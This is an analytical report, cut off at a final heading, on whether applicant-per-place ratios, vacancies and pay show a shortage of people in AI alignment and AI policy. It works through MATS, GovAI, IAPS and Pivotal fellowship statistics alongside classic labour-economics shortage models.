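# Hiring and application data as evidence of neglect in AI alignment and AI policy

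## How a shortage of people would show in alignment research and AI policy

Technical alignment research is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. AI policy work is research, advice, advocacy and government work on the rules and institutions that govern advanced AI. Much of this policy work aims to reduce catastrophic risk, including the part that shares donors and recruits with alignment. People deciding whether to enter or fund either field often ask which has the greater shortage of people. They usually judge by applications per place on training programmes, unfilled posts, salaries, and funders' reports that money is easier to find than people to fund.

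### Employers, donors and ways in

Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at nonprofit research groups such as Redwood Research and METR, at universities, and in a few government bodies, the best known of which is the UK AI Security Institute. People who work on AI policy are spread more widely, across think tanks, advocacy groups, ministries, regulators, legislators' offices, universities, and the policy teams of the same AI companies.

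Companies pay their staff from revenue and investors' money, and governments pay on fixed scales. Nonprofits and fellowships are funded mostly by philanthropic grants, and by far the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. A nonprofit that trains alignment researchers has no customers, so its income would not rise if twice as many good people applied.

Some people enter either field through a doctorate, a company job or a civil service post, but many others enter through a fellowship, a paid, fixed-term programme that usually lasts between about three months and two years. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual academic and company pipelines, gives the terms of the main ones. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), the largest technical programme, runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and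 assigns each fellow a mentor; some fellows stay for another six to twelve months. It pays $1,250 a week and provides $2,000 a week of computing. LASR Labs in London pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, during which small teams work on a publishable project. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month. ARENA is a preparatory bootcamp of four to five weeks that teaches engineers the skills the research programmes look for. The MATS Residency is a level above the fellowships and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, but takes at most 30 people annually.

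AI policy has its own programmes. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, runs summer fellowships in London and Washington. Its London track takes people in communications, operations and programme management as well as policy. The ten-week ERA fellowship in Cambridge covers both safety and governance, and the Longitude DC Intensive takes technical people who want to move into policy. As cleverhack notes, most programmes in both fields admit people once or twice a year, through short application windows. They announce the stipend beforehand, and the selective ones reject far more applicants than they accept.

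### Neglect, and why people look for it in hiring data

A field is neglected to the extent that it receives little effort relative to the useful work available, so that one more person or dollar would add a lot. Both the effort and the available work are hard to measure. A headcount depends on whom one counts. In *A General View of the Technological Professions*, Blank and Stigler (1957) had to choose between a census figure of about 540,000 American engineers for 1950 and the professional societies' figure of about 400,000. The amount of useful work left to do is even harder to measure because nobody keeps a register of it.

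Hiring data are at least countable and recent. They also bear directly on a newcomer's decision, because someone who wonders whether a field needs more people mostly wants to know what would happen if they applied. An unfilled post looks like direct evidence that an employer considers some work worth paying for and cannot find anyone to do it. Whether a field with many unfilled posts is neglected is a separate and harder question.

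A field has a talent constraint when hiring an additional suitable person would raise output more than spending the same money on something else. It has a funding constraint when suitable people and projects exist but nobody can pay for them. A field can have both at once, at different levels of seniority, and both definitions depend heavily on who counts as suitable.

### What economists mean by a shortage

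*How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines an occupational shortage as a sustained gap in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing pay and conditions, in a particular place at a particular time. If employers would hire 100 people at today's salary and only 80 will take the job, the shortage is 20. The idea would hardly make sense in a market without friction. *How to Define Labour Shortage* (Köllő, Nagy and Tóth) compares it to a shortage of Ferraris, which disappears for any buyer willing to pay enough. Shortages can last in real markets because pay takes a while to change and people take longer to train.

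The classic dispute concerned American engineers in the 1950s, when many people claimed that the country had too few. Blank and Stigler showed that the number of chemists and engineers grew 17 times as fast as the labour force between 1870 and 1950. That growth alone didn't establish whether there was a shortage, because demand could have outrun supply or supply could have kept up.

According to Köllő and colleagues, Blank and Stigler considered three meanings of "shortage". The first was that a country has fewer engineers than an important social goal requires, in this case matching the Soviet Union. They rejected this meaning because it had no clear criterion. The second was that demand exceeds supply at the going wage while something stops pay or people from adjusting, but their data for 1929 to 1954 showed no sign of such a barrier. The third was that supply grows more slowly than demand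 at recent wage levels, which should raise pay relative to other occupations. They adopted this third meaning and used relative pay as their test.

Blank and Stigler used relative pay to test whether there was a shortage of engineers. According to the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, a polemic against the shortage claims, they found that engineers' salaries had fallen since 1939 relative to the earnings of doctors, dentists, lawyers and manufacturing workers, and concluded that supply had outgrown demand. The test is reliable only if workers can move between jobs and pay is free to respond, and Blank and Stigler had first satisfied themselves that both conditions held for engineers.

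The meaning of "shortage" that they rejected is also the closest to neglect. Barnow and colleagues return to it, using Arrow and Capron's term, "social demand shortage". In this kind of shortage, the market clears and every post is filled, but society still has fewer of these workers than it would like. Neither vacancies nor rising pay would reveal it.

Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, came back to the engineers with a different idea. A shortage for them consists of vacancies that employers cannot fill at the pay they currently offer, and it can last for years if demand keeps rising while pay trails behind. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for the RAND Corporation. For a single market it comes down to two statements. Pay rises in proportion to the number of unfilled posts, X:

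dp/dt = kX

Here p is pay and k measures how fast employers react. The shortage in turn grows with demand and shrinks as pay rises:

dX/dt = e − mkX

where e is the number of posts that new demand adds each year, and m is the number of posts by which one unit of extra pay narrows the gap, partly by drawing people in and partly by putting employers off. Starting from balance, the shortage climbs towards e/(mk) and stays there, while pay ends up rising at the steady rate e/m.

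In an invented example, demand grows by 20 posts a year, each extra $10,000 of salary closes a gap of 20 posts, and employers raise salaries by $500 a year for every vacancy. The market settles at 20 permanent vacancies, with pay rising by $10,000 a year. If employers instead raise salaries by $250 per vacancy, pay ends up rising by the same $10,000 a year, but 40 posts stay empty. The speed of a pay rise is therefore a poor guide to the size of the shortage. If employers do not react at all, salaries never move and vacancies grow by 20 a year without limit, yet the relative-pay test would show no shortage.

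Arrow also analyzed several linked markets together, because physicists and engineers can do some of each other's work. When demand rises in one such market, pay usually rises in all of them in the long run, even where demand has not changed. Alignment researchers can often take ordinary machine-learning jobs, so their pay could rise steeply because AI companies want more machine-learning engineers, even if demand for alignment research has not grown.

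Shortages of this kind can end quickly when employers are free to raise pay. Freeman and Salzman (2018), in their introduction to *U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy*, describe how American companies hired few petroleum engineers for decades, then raised starting salaries when demand jumped early in this century. The number of graduates began to climb within two or three years, and by 2015 it was five times its 2005–06 level. Two leading departments in Texas tried to limit their intake for fear of a glut, but other departments took the students, and the universities ended up producing more engineers than the industry was hiring, just as the oil price fell.

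People can also enter a field without graduating from its training programs. In the 1940s, by Blank and Stigler's count, American engineering gained about 333,000 new people, while engineering schools produced only 192,100 graduates. Most of the rest had learned on the job. A count of fellowship graduates would likewise miss people who learned alignment or policy work on the job.

### The signs that officials look for

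The Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the UK government on shortage lists for work visas, set out four indicators of shortage in its *Shortage Methodology review* (2023): the change in real median hourly pay; the change in total hours worked; the number of people who used to work in the occupation and now have no job; and online vacancies per 100 employees. Each can change for reasons other than a shortage. Total hours, for instance, may rise because employers are filling their vacancies, and fall because the workforce is ageing. The committee had previously combined nine indicators into one overall ranking. It decided to read the four new ones separately, because an overall rank can hide what each indicator shows, but kept the old ranking for internal use as further evidence.

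The Migration Advisory Committee's *Temporary Shortage List Review* (2026) used a slightly different set of measures: hourly pay, weekly hours, job adverts per 100 employees and how long adverts stayed open. The committee compared each measure with the national trend from 2019 to 2025, since an occupation in a generally tight labour market may be no worse off than any other. It treated none of the measures as decisive, set no pass mark, and gave more weight to evidence from employers, unions and government departments. It found some of that evidence unconvincing, because many submissions cited competition from other sectors as proof of a shortage without always explaining why better pay, conditions or training would not solve the problem.

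Barnow and colleagues look for signs of a shortage in what employers do. An employer who is short of people should advertise more widely, offer overtime or bonuses, lower the minimum qualifications, train people, raise pay, or eventually turn work down. The researchers expect to see some of these signs, though not all at once. When they applied this approach to four American occupations reputed to have shortages, including pharmacists and special education teachers, they found no current shortage in any of them. The recession at the time was probably a large part of the reason.

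Vacancy counts are also imperfect evidence of a shortage. Some posts are empty in any healthy market, and the Migration Policy Institute points out that occupations with short tenures and high turnover have more vacancies even when job seekers are plentiful. It also imagines a firm that wants a software programmer who understands the genetics of rare cattle breeds. The firm may search for a long time because its requirements are so specific, even if there are plenty of programmers. An AI policy employer that wants machine-learning skill, experience in a legislature, the right citizenship and a home in Washington is in a similar position.

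Vacancy counts can also understate a shortage. Köllő and colleagues report that over 80 per cent of Hungarian industrial firms complained of a shortage, while the vacancies those firms reported came to barely two per cent. Some firms may have exaggerated, but others never open a post they expect to be unable to fill. Köllő and colleagues also cite research finding that Russian industrial firms that complained of shortages were less efficient than average and paid lower wages.

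Nobody can run the official shortage assessment for alignment or AI policy, because neither field has its own occupational code. Both would also be too small for the official surveys, since the Migration Advisory Committee discards any figure based on fewer than 25 people. The remaining evidence is scattered across programme statistics, job adverts, salary lists, other surveys and testimony.

### Where the two fields leave the textbook

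All these tests assume that pay responds to scarcity. In much of alignment and AI policy it barely does, because fellowship stipends are fixed. MATS pays $1,250 a week whether 500 people apply or 5,000. A business with that many applicants might cut the wage, or hire more of them and sell what they make. A fellowship has nothing to sell, and it gains little by paying less, since a lower stipend drives away people without savings before people without talent. The extra applicants therefore wait for places. This is again Arrow's equation with k at zero, but with a surplus of people instead of a shortage.

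The number of places depends on two other quantities. One is the donor's budget. At MATS rates, 12 weeks of stipend and computing come to $39,000 per fellow before anyone has paid for housing, food or staff. The other is supervision capacity, the number of junior people that a field's experienced staff can train and manage well. Whichever runs out first sets the limit:

places = the smaller of (budget ÷ cost per place) and (supervisors × juniors per supervisor)

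The number of applicants appears nowhere in that formula, unless there are too few good ones to fill the places.

A shortage shows differently in senior posts. In the usual account, a shortage leads employers to lower their hiring bar, the lowest quality of candidate they will take rather than leave a post empty. Barnow and colleagues count lower qualifications among the signs of a shortage. But a small research group may keep its bar where it is, because a weak hire takes up the time of the few people able to supervise. Its vacancies then reflect both how selective it is and how scarce people are.

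Other employers fit the textbook model of a labor market to different degrees. AI companies can raise salaries freely, so the relative-pay test works best for them, subject to Arrow's warning about linked markets. In government, rules on citizenship or security clearance shut out many candidates at any salary, and pay scales move slowly. Barnow and colleagues found the same problem with pay in health care, where a third party often sets the wage, which prevents pay from signaling a shortage.

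So applicants and vacancies have to be read together. Four combinations are worth telling apart.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Many applicants, filled posts | Places are scarce, and people are not. The limit is money or supervision. | Most applicants fall below the bar and the field has just enough good ones |
| Many applicants, empty senior posts | Experienced people are scarce, and their absence also holds down the number of junior places | A very high bar, low senior pay, or a wish for a rare mix of skills |
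| Few applicants, empty posts | A talent constraint at every level | Poor pay, little publicity, or rules on citizenship and location |
| Few applicants, few posts | Little effort of any kind; the field may be neglected without any shortage | There is little useful work to do |

The last row is the difficult case. A field that nobody funds and nobody has heard of has no vacancies and no applicants, so hiring data show no sign of a shortage.

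Applicants and empty posts can also coexist for reasons unrelated to seniority. Köllő and colleagues describe the standard model, in which the number of hires depends on the number of job seekers, the number of vacancies, and how well the market matches them. When information is poor, moving is costly, or job seekers' skills differ from those employers want, many people remain without jobs while many posts remain empty, and this can persist. Fellowships that open for a few weeks a year and policy jobs tied to one capital are prone to this kind of mismatch.

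### Too many juniors and too few seniors

An example with invented numbers shows why the second row of the table is not a contradiction. A field has 60 senior posts, 40 of them filled. Each senior person can supervise three juniors, so the field has room for 120 juniors. This year 1,200 people apply for those places, and 240 of them are good enough.

This field has ten applicants for every junior place and turns away 120 good candidates, while a third of its senior posts are empty. Juniors therefore see a surplus of people while research directors see a shortage. One more good junior adds almost nothing, because someone nearly as good would have taken the place. One more senior person does senior work and also opens three junior places, which candidates who were turned away can fill immediately.

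Extra fellowship money helps only if senior staff have time to supervise more fellows. Suppose a senior hire costs $300,000 a year and a fellowship place costs $40,000. The money for one senior hire would pay for seven more fellows, but if nobody has time to supervise them, spending it on stipends achieves nothing. This is a talent constraint at the senior level. Now suppose donors give $3.6 million for fellowships, enough for 90 places, when the seniors could take on 30 more people and good candidates are waiting. Only money is missing, so this is a funding constraint at the junior level. The two situations look nearly the same from outside, with 20 senior posts empty in both, ten applicants per place in the first and about thirteen in the second.

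The queue of juniors also won't fix the shortage of seniors soon. If one junior in ten becomes senior each year, the 120 juniors yield 12 new seniors. If one senior in ten leaves, the field loses four, for a net gain of eight. If employers create eight new senior posts in the same year, there are still 20 vacancies at the end of it. This is the lasting shortage Arrow and Capron describe, and it occurs even as many applicants are rejected. Experienced recruits from a machine-learning team or a legislator's office would close the gap faster. How many of them come depends on pay and on how well their experience carries over.

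## Applicants per place in fellowships

Applicants for junior places are the easiest group to count in either field, because several fellowships publish how many people applied and how many got in. Applicants per place is the number of applications divided by the number of places offered, so a programme that accepts 5 per cent of its applicants has 20 applicants per place. Comparing alignment with policy on this measure is harder, because most programmes recruit mainly for one field and differ in pay, length, location and publicity.

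### One programme that recruits for both fields

MATS provides the closest to a like-for-like comparison, because it takes alignment and policy researchers in the same round, through the same first form. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026, or about 17 applicants per offer. That page is one of 31 analyses, and their overview, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026 and names no author. The analyses use MATS's own application records and were meant to help design the selection process for the autumn cohort.

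Applicants went through three stages. In the first, they described their background and motivation and selected the research tracks that interested them, and a language model screened out the tenth who clearly fell below a minimum bar. In the second, a language model scored the remaining applications against written rubrics. The 804 people who reached the third stage applied to particular mentors. Mentors ranked 189 of them, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

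The ratio of applicants to offers depends on the stage from which one counts. It is 17 to one counting from the first form, about six to one counting from the third stage, and one and a half to one among the people whom a mentor ranked. This is also true of earlier rounds. In summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3 per cent of everyone who submitted the first form, but about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage.

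The Empirical track, for researchers who run experiments on AI models, had 1,683 applicants and 107 offers, or about 16 applicants per offer. The Policy and Strategy track had 445 applicants and 17 offers, or about 26 per offer. The policy track therefore had about two-thirds more applicants per offer than the empirical one.

But applicants could tick several tracks, and MATS counts each person in every track they ticked. The five tracks add up to 3,465 applicants and 186 offers, so the average applicant ticked about 1.6 tracks. Someone who ticked both Empirical and Policy and then went to work with an empirical mentor still appears among the 17 policy offers, so the number of people who got in to do policy research may be lower than 17. Many of the 445 policy applicants may also have ticked that box as an afterthought, in which case fewer than 445 people were seriously seeking a policy place.

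The gap could also be partly luck. The acceptance rates are 6.4 per cent for Empirical and 3.8 per cent for Policy and Strategy, a difference of 2.5 percentage points before rounding. If both groups had really had the same chance, the standard error, which is the typical size of a difference that luck alone would produce, would be

√[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)] = √[0.058 × 0.942 × (1/1,683 + 1/445)] ≈ 0.0125

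where p is the acceptance rate of the two groups combined and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. The observed gap is about two standard errors, which luck would produce roughly one time in twenty. The formula also assumes that nobody is in both groups, and here some people are.

The same figures also allow a comparison between two groups that don't overlap. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had ticked Empirical and 19 had not. Those 19 came from the 520 applicants who left the box empty, which makes about 27 applicants per offer, against 16 among those who ticked it. The gap is now 2.3 standard errors. However, the 520 include theorists and computing specialists as well as policy people, so this is better evidence of lighter competition among empirical researchers than of especially heavy competition among policy researchers.

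The policy applicants fell behind late in the process. About 45 per cent of them reached the third stage, compared with 38 per cent of the empirical applicants. Mentors then ranked 15 per cent of the remaining policy applicants and 23 per cent of the remaining empirical applicants. MATS scored the empirical track with a separate formula, so the early stages may not have been equally strict. Still, the number of places mentors have matters most at the ranking stage, so a shortage of policy mentors could explain the gap, as could policy mentors being more selective.

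### Programmes with hundreds of applicants per place

The dedicated policy fellowships report far more applicants per place. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025). That is at least 193 applicants per place, or an acceptance rate of about 0.5 per cent.

GovAI had even more applications per fellow. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 18,000 applications for the year and 81 seasonal fellows, who spend three months on a supervised research project. The director's note in the same report gives 74 fellows. That is 222 applications per fellow using the first count and 243 using the second.

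The 18,000 may not all have been competing for those places. GovAI gives the total while discussing the seasonal fellowships, but it also took 15 research scholars for a year, and 16 people completed its part-time policy course. If the applications covered all three programmes, there were about 160 applicants for each of 112 places. The application dates also make the ratio uncertain. cleverhack notes that applications for GovAI's summer 2027 fellowships closed in November 2026. If GovAI kept a similar calendar a year earlier, some of the people who applied in 2025 wanted places in 2026, when it planned to host about 100 fellows. Dividing by 100 gives 180 applicants per place. GovAI's ratio remains far from that of the MATS policy track under any of these corrections.

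Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, recruits for both fields. Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* lists its areas as technical safety, governance and policy, technical governance, and the overlap of AI with biology. Pivotal puts its usual acceptance rate at around 3 per cent and that of similar programmes at 1 to 5 per cent. At 3 per cent, a cohort of about 25 fellows implies some 830 applicants.

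cleverhack cites an estimate, from a roadmap on the forum LessWrong, that the alignment fellowship Anthropic runs with its own researchers as mentors accepted about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applications. The same roadmap gives acceptance rates of 3 to 10 per cent for selective full-time programmes and closer to 20 per cent, or about five applicants per place, for part-time remote ones.

| Programme | Year | Field | Applicants | Places or offers | Applicants per place |
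|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, all tracks | Summer 2026 | Both | 2,203 | 126 | 17 |
| MATS, Empirical | Summer 2026 | Alignment | 1,683 | 107 | 16 |
| MATS, Theory | Summer 2026 | Alignment | 687 | 36 | 19 |
| MATS, Technical Governance | Summer 2026 | Mixed | 373 | 20 | 19 |
| MATS, Policy and Strategy | Summer 2026 | Policy | 445 | 17 | 26 |
| MATS, Compute Infrastructure | Summer 2026 | Mixed | 277 | 6 | 46 |
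| Pivotal | 2026 | Both | about 830 (implied) | about 25 | about 33 |
| Anthropic Fellows | Estimate of May 2026 | Alignment | over 2,000 | about 32 (implied) | about 60 |
| IAPS | 2025 | Policy | over 5,600 | 29 | over 190 |
| GovAI seasonal fellowships | 2024 | Policy | 9,700 | 36 (implied) | 269 |
| GovAI seasonal fellowships | 2025 | Policy | 18,000 | 81 | 222 |

The MATS policy track and the IAPS fellowship both train people for AI policy research, but their ratios of applicants to places differ more than sevenfold. Something other than the field must account for most of that difference. So although GovAI has about 14 times as many applicants per place as the MATS Empirical track, this doesn't show that policy is 14 times as crowded as alignment. The only comparison within a single programme gives a factor of 1.7.

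The six offers in Compute Infrastructure are too few to support a conclusion. According to MATS's commentary, that track passed a larger share of people than Empirical at most stages, but its numbers in MATS's table are lower than Empirical's at every stage.

### Why two policy programmes can differ sevenfold

Pivotal offers prospective applicants a small calculator for deciding whether to apply, and it goes a long way towards explaining the large ratios. Leaving out a small allowance for what people learn by applying, an application is worthwhile if

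chance of a place × (stipend + other benefits − income given up) > hours spent × value of an hour

One of Pivotal's examples is an undergraduate who values an hour at £20 and would give up £3,000 of part-time earnings. The stipend is £7,500, and the student values everything else, such as contacts, training and the good the work might do, at £8,000. A place is then worth £12,500 more than the alternative. If the application takes four hours, that time is worth £80, and applying makes sense if the chance of getting a place is better than about 1 in 156. If it takes one hour, the threshold is 1 in 625.

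Nothing in that calculation measures how badly a field needs people. A short form and an attractive place are enough to make applying reasonable for each of hundreds of applicants per place, whether the field is crowded or empty. Most of those applicants also know more about their own chances than they could learn from the average acceptance rate, and a strong candidate may have far better odds than 1 in 200.

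Pivotal's application used to take two to four hours, by its own estimate. The programme has since cut the main form to less than an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor, because the calculator showed how much application time mattered. Other things equal, the shorter form should raise Pivotal's ratio of applicants to places even if interest in AI safety stays flat. MATS says its first form takes one or two hours, though applicants who get further may face interviews, work tests and coding assessments.

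Under the same formula, pay affects experienced people differently. Pivotal's second example is a professional who earns £16,000 over the fellowship period, values an hour at £60 and values the benefits beyond the stipend at £10,000. For this person, a place is worth only £1,500 more than keeping their current job. Even with a 10 per cent chance of getting in, the expected gain is £150, which is less than the £180 value of three hours spent on the application. So the applicants are largely people with little income to give up, and their number is poor evidence about the supply of experienced candidates.

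Some policy programmes have begun to recruit that second group separately. Horizon (2025) places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington for up to two years. Its newest level is for people with at least 12 years of full-time work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy jobs in Europe, planned a programme for people with at least ten years' experience because they face particular obstacles to changing jobs in mid-career. Each new level adds applicants, so a rise in a programme's total may reflect wider eligibility.

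Policy programmes can draw on a much wider pool of applicants. Horizon doesn't ask for policy experience, and its fellows have included historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is open to everyone from newcomers to more experienced people. The empirical track at MATS, by contrast, bases 35 per cent of an applicant's score on technical execution, meaning machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. Many people can tell that they would do badly, and don't apply. The policy applicants at MATS may also be unusually well informed, since they had to find a policy track inside a programme best known for technical research.

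Where a programme advertises has a similar effect. Horizon's notice on Binghamton's careers site reaches students of every subject. MATS sent a reminder about its summer round to a specialist research mailing list, where most readers already do related work. A general scholarship board would be the least targeted, because its users may be looking for any funded opportunity. One listing there could add hundreds of applications but hardly any candidates whom the programme would consider. Pivotal also uses a narrower method, paying $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it later accepts.

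Remote places can raise or lower the number of applicants per place. They attract applicants who can't move to London, Berkeley or Washington, but they're also cheap to provide, so programmes can offer more of them. SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pays no stipend, accepted about 300 people in a single batch, roughly three times as many as MATS did at the time. The larger number of places helps to explain why part-time remote programmes accept about a fifth of their applicants even though almost anyone can take part. MATS offered some remote places in summer 2026, where the mentor preferred it.

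It's hard to say how much each of these features contributes to the sevenfold gap between IAPS and the MATS policy track, but together they could plausibly explain all of it. The raw ratios from single-field programmes are therefore close to useless for comparing alignment with policy.

### The same people in several queues

Each of these figures covers a single programme, and many people apply to several, so the same person can be counted more than once. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, for example, yeedrag (2025) described applying to various AI safety fellowships in one season, with a CV that included an internship in testing AI systems for weaknesses and a first-author conference paper.

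Suppose five programmes have 40 places each, and the same 1,000 people apply to all five. Every programme reports 25 applicants per place, but across the field there are 1,000 people for 200 places, or five per place. If the same people each applied to only one programme, the programmes would report an average of five applicants per place. A rise in reported ratios from five to 25 can therefore come entirely from people sending more applications, which they are likely to do once they hear that fellowships have become competitive.

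Counts from successive years overlap too. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, or 26 per cent, had applied in an earlier round. Adding up MATS applications over several years would therefore count many people at least twice. GovAI ran three cohorts in 2025, so even its figure for a single year may include the same person more than once.

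Places overlap as well, though probably less. A person with three offers can accept only one, so programmes have a reason to make more offers than they have places. MATS made 126 offers for a cohort of about 120. Some people also do one fellowship after another, taking up two junior places on the way to one job. Pivotal, for example, lists Anthropic's fellowship among its alumni's next positions.

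The 18,000 applications at GovAI and 5,600 at IAPS therefore don't show that 23,600 people want to work in AI policy. The true number could be much smaller, but the overlap would have to be remarkably large to bring it down to the 110 fellows that GovAI and IAPS together took.

### Whether it has become harder to get in

Getting a place at MATS became harder between 2022 and 2025. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes the first full-scale cohort, which had 31 fellows and seven mentors. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants that summer, which implies a pool of about 94 people, or three applicants per place. Three years later it accepted 4.3 per cent, or one applicant in 23.

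The summer 2026 figure is a little higher, at 5.7 per cent, but the rise may mean little because MATS replaced separate reviews by each research group with one central review that year. Over the four years, the number of applicants grew about 23-fold and the number of places about fourfold.

Pivotal's staff made a rough guess that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes held roughly steady over the two years or so to 2026, because places grew along with interest. Their one example was Pivotal's own growth from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. They also thought the best applicants had become more exceptional, while the standard needed to get the last place had stayed about the same.

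GovAI's acceptance rate rose slightly between 2024 and 2025, from about 0.37 to 0.45 per cent, even though applications nearly doubled. The number of seasonal fellows grew by 125 per cent, which implies 36 fellows in 2024. With the director's figure of 74 fellows for 2025, the acceptance rate still rose, to 0.41 per cent.

MATS's recent rise from 4.3 to 5.7 per cent also fits Pivotal's view. The fall from 33 per cent doesn't, but most of it probably came before the period that Pivotal's staff had in mind, since the acceptance rate of a programme that begins with fewer than 100 applicants can fall a lot as people hear about it. Pivotal's view is therefore reasonable for 2024 to 2026 but wrong for MATS's whole history. It may not hold for long at GovAI, which planned to add only about a quarter more places in 2026. If applications doubled again, GovAI would have more than 350 applicants per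 place.

Fellowships can also grow very fast while their acceptance rates stay steady. Anthropic began its fellowship with a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has counted more than 200 fellows since early 2025. GovAI more than doubled its seasonal fellows in 2025, when its total spending almost doubled to $11.9 million. Organisations with enough money and staff can evidently add places quickly, and so far enough people have applied that applicants still far outnumber places.

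Mentors have had to compete for places too. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 and 27 per cent of those who applied for its winter 2026 programme. The number of fellows per mentor fell from more than four in the first cohort to about 1.2 in summer 2026, when some 100 mentors took about 120 fellows. Both trends count against the idea that MATS is small simply because too few people are willing to supervise.

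People who are willing to mentor may not be able to do it well. MATS selects mentors for quality and for a spread of research topics, so the people it rejected may have been too inexperienced, or may have worked on subjects that others already covered. Employers' accounts of how many good supervisors they have are separate evidence. But an outside donor who wanted to know whether more money would buy more places at MATS should ask about the 73 per cent of prospective mentors it rejected and the 63 applicants on the summer waiting list, each of whom at least one mentor had ranked.

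In Europe, the source of funding can matter as much as the amount. Talos Network helps about 50 people a year through an eight-week reading group and a week in Brussels, then finds paid placements for the best of them. Most of its money has historically come from Coefficient Giving. Talos reports that some government institutions and think tanks are reluctant to accept staff funded by a single American donor, or cannot under their rules, so a larger grant from Coefficient Giving might not open places there. Talos was raising €200,000 from other sources for placements in European governments, enough for ten people at its estimate of €20,000 per six-month junior placement.

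### Which kinds of work the places are for

The number of places is itself informative, because each one means somebody is prepared to pay for and supervise a certain kind of work. At MATS, most of that work is empirical. Of the 126 people with offers in summer 2026, 85 per cent had ticked the Empirical track and at most 13 per cent could have gone to a policy mentor. Because the tracks overlap, these shares describe successful applicants' interests, and only roughly what they ended up doing.

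Lists of projects show more directly what research is being done. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) collects the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had published, and labels each with its research themes. Garg, who had been applying to such programmes mostly without success, treats each project as a bet by senior people on what the next researchers should learn.

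A count of projects by theme measures what mentors want to supervise, not which themes applicants would have chosen or which ones lack people relative to the useful work available. A theme may have many projects because people in the field consider it urgent, or simply because it suits a three-month project. Projects also differ in size, so a mentor with five fellows and a mentor with one may each count as a single entry.

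The four lists also leave out GovAI, IAPS, Talos and Horizon, so they would understate policy even if every label were right. GovAI and IAPS hosted 110 fellows in 2025, and Talos hosts about 50 a year. Counting only the 17 offers in the MATS policy track would miss these roughly 160 places.

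## What selection and placement records say about applicants

A large number of applicants to a fellowship shows a surplus of people only if enough of them could do the work, which acceptance rates don't measure. The fullest records come from MATS, whose analyses of its selection process also cover mentors' ratings of fellows it admitted earlier. These records mostly concern alignment researchers, so this section has less evidence on policy applicants.

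### How MATS got from 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the counts below.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | A low minimum bar |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% | Mostly a score, with the cut placed to suit mentors' reading time |
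| Drew interest from a mentor | 519 | 23.6% | An invitation to a work test or interview, or a ranking |
| Ranked by a mentor | 189 | 8.6% | A mentor's judgement |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | The number of places |

Only the first screen tested applicants against a fixed minimum. The next cut was the largest, removing 1,187 people, about 60 per cent of those left. MATS ranked applicants by score and set the cutoff so that mentors could review everyone who remained. With twice as many mentors, some of the 1,187 would have gone through on the same application.

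Inviting an applicant to a work test or interview takes a mentor little effort, so 519 is a generous count of the people who looked promising. The 189 whom mentors ranked are a stricter count. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* uses rankings as its main measure of success because cohort size limits offers but not rankings. That is mostly right, but a mentor with one place has little reason to rank ten people, so 189 is closer to a minimum. The 63 ranked applicants who went on the waiting list are the clearest case of people MATS turned away for lack of room.

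Mentors ranked 147 applicants who had ticked the Empirical track, and 107 of them received offers, or 1.4 ranked applicants per offer. For Policy and Strategy, mentors ranked 30 and 17 received offers, or 1.8 per offer. The policy surplus looks slightly larger relative to offers, as it did among all applicants, but it is only 13 people on a waiting list, some of whom had also ticked other tracks.

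MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* puts 1,059 people at the mentor stage, which is inconsistent with the count of 804. Mentors ranked 18 per cent of the people they could have considered if the higher count is right, and 24 per cent if the lower one is.

### People below the cut

Some applicants reached mentors despite scoring below the cut, and their results allow a rough estimate of how many of the others were good enough. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 118 such people, whom a language model had matched with particular mentors' research. Mentors ranked 13 of them, or 11 per cent, against 19 per cent of all empirical applicants at that stage. At the 11 per cent rate, mentors would have ranked 98 of the other 892 empirical applicants who fell below the cut. The true number is probably lower, because the 118 had higher scores and had already looked promising for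 a particular project. Even a quarter of the rate would add about 25 people to the 189.

MATS also admitted 14 people because they had done very well on a coding test, and mentors ranked five of them. MATS counts this as a clear success, since mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people admitted in the normal way. That comparison is doubtful because the low scorers' recorded scores were probably missing or wrong. They averaged 0.06, while the applicants MATS rejected averaged 1.78. Five out of 14 is higher than the 19 per cent for everyone, but the difference could easily be luck.

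A third group had trained with Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who selects fellows through a separate process. Fourteen of these trainees scored below the cutoff, but mentors still ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's process. Either the score undervalues something Nanda can see after working with people, or he wants something it wasn't designed to measure. In both cases, an experienced supervisor wanted people the central process would have rejected.

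### Whether applications predict performance

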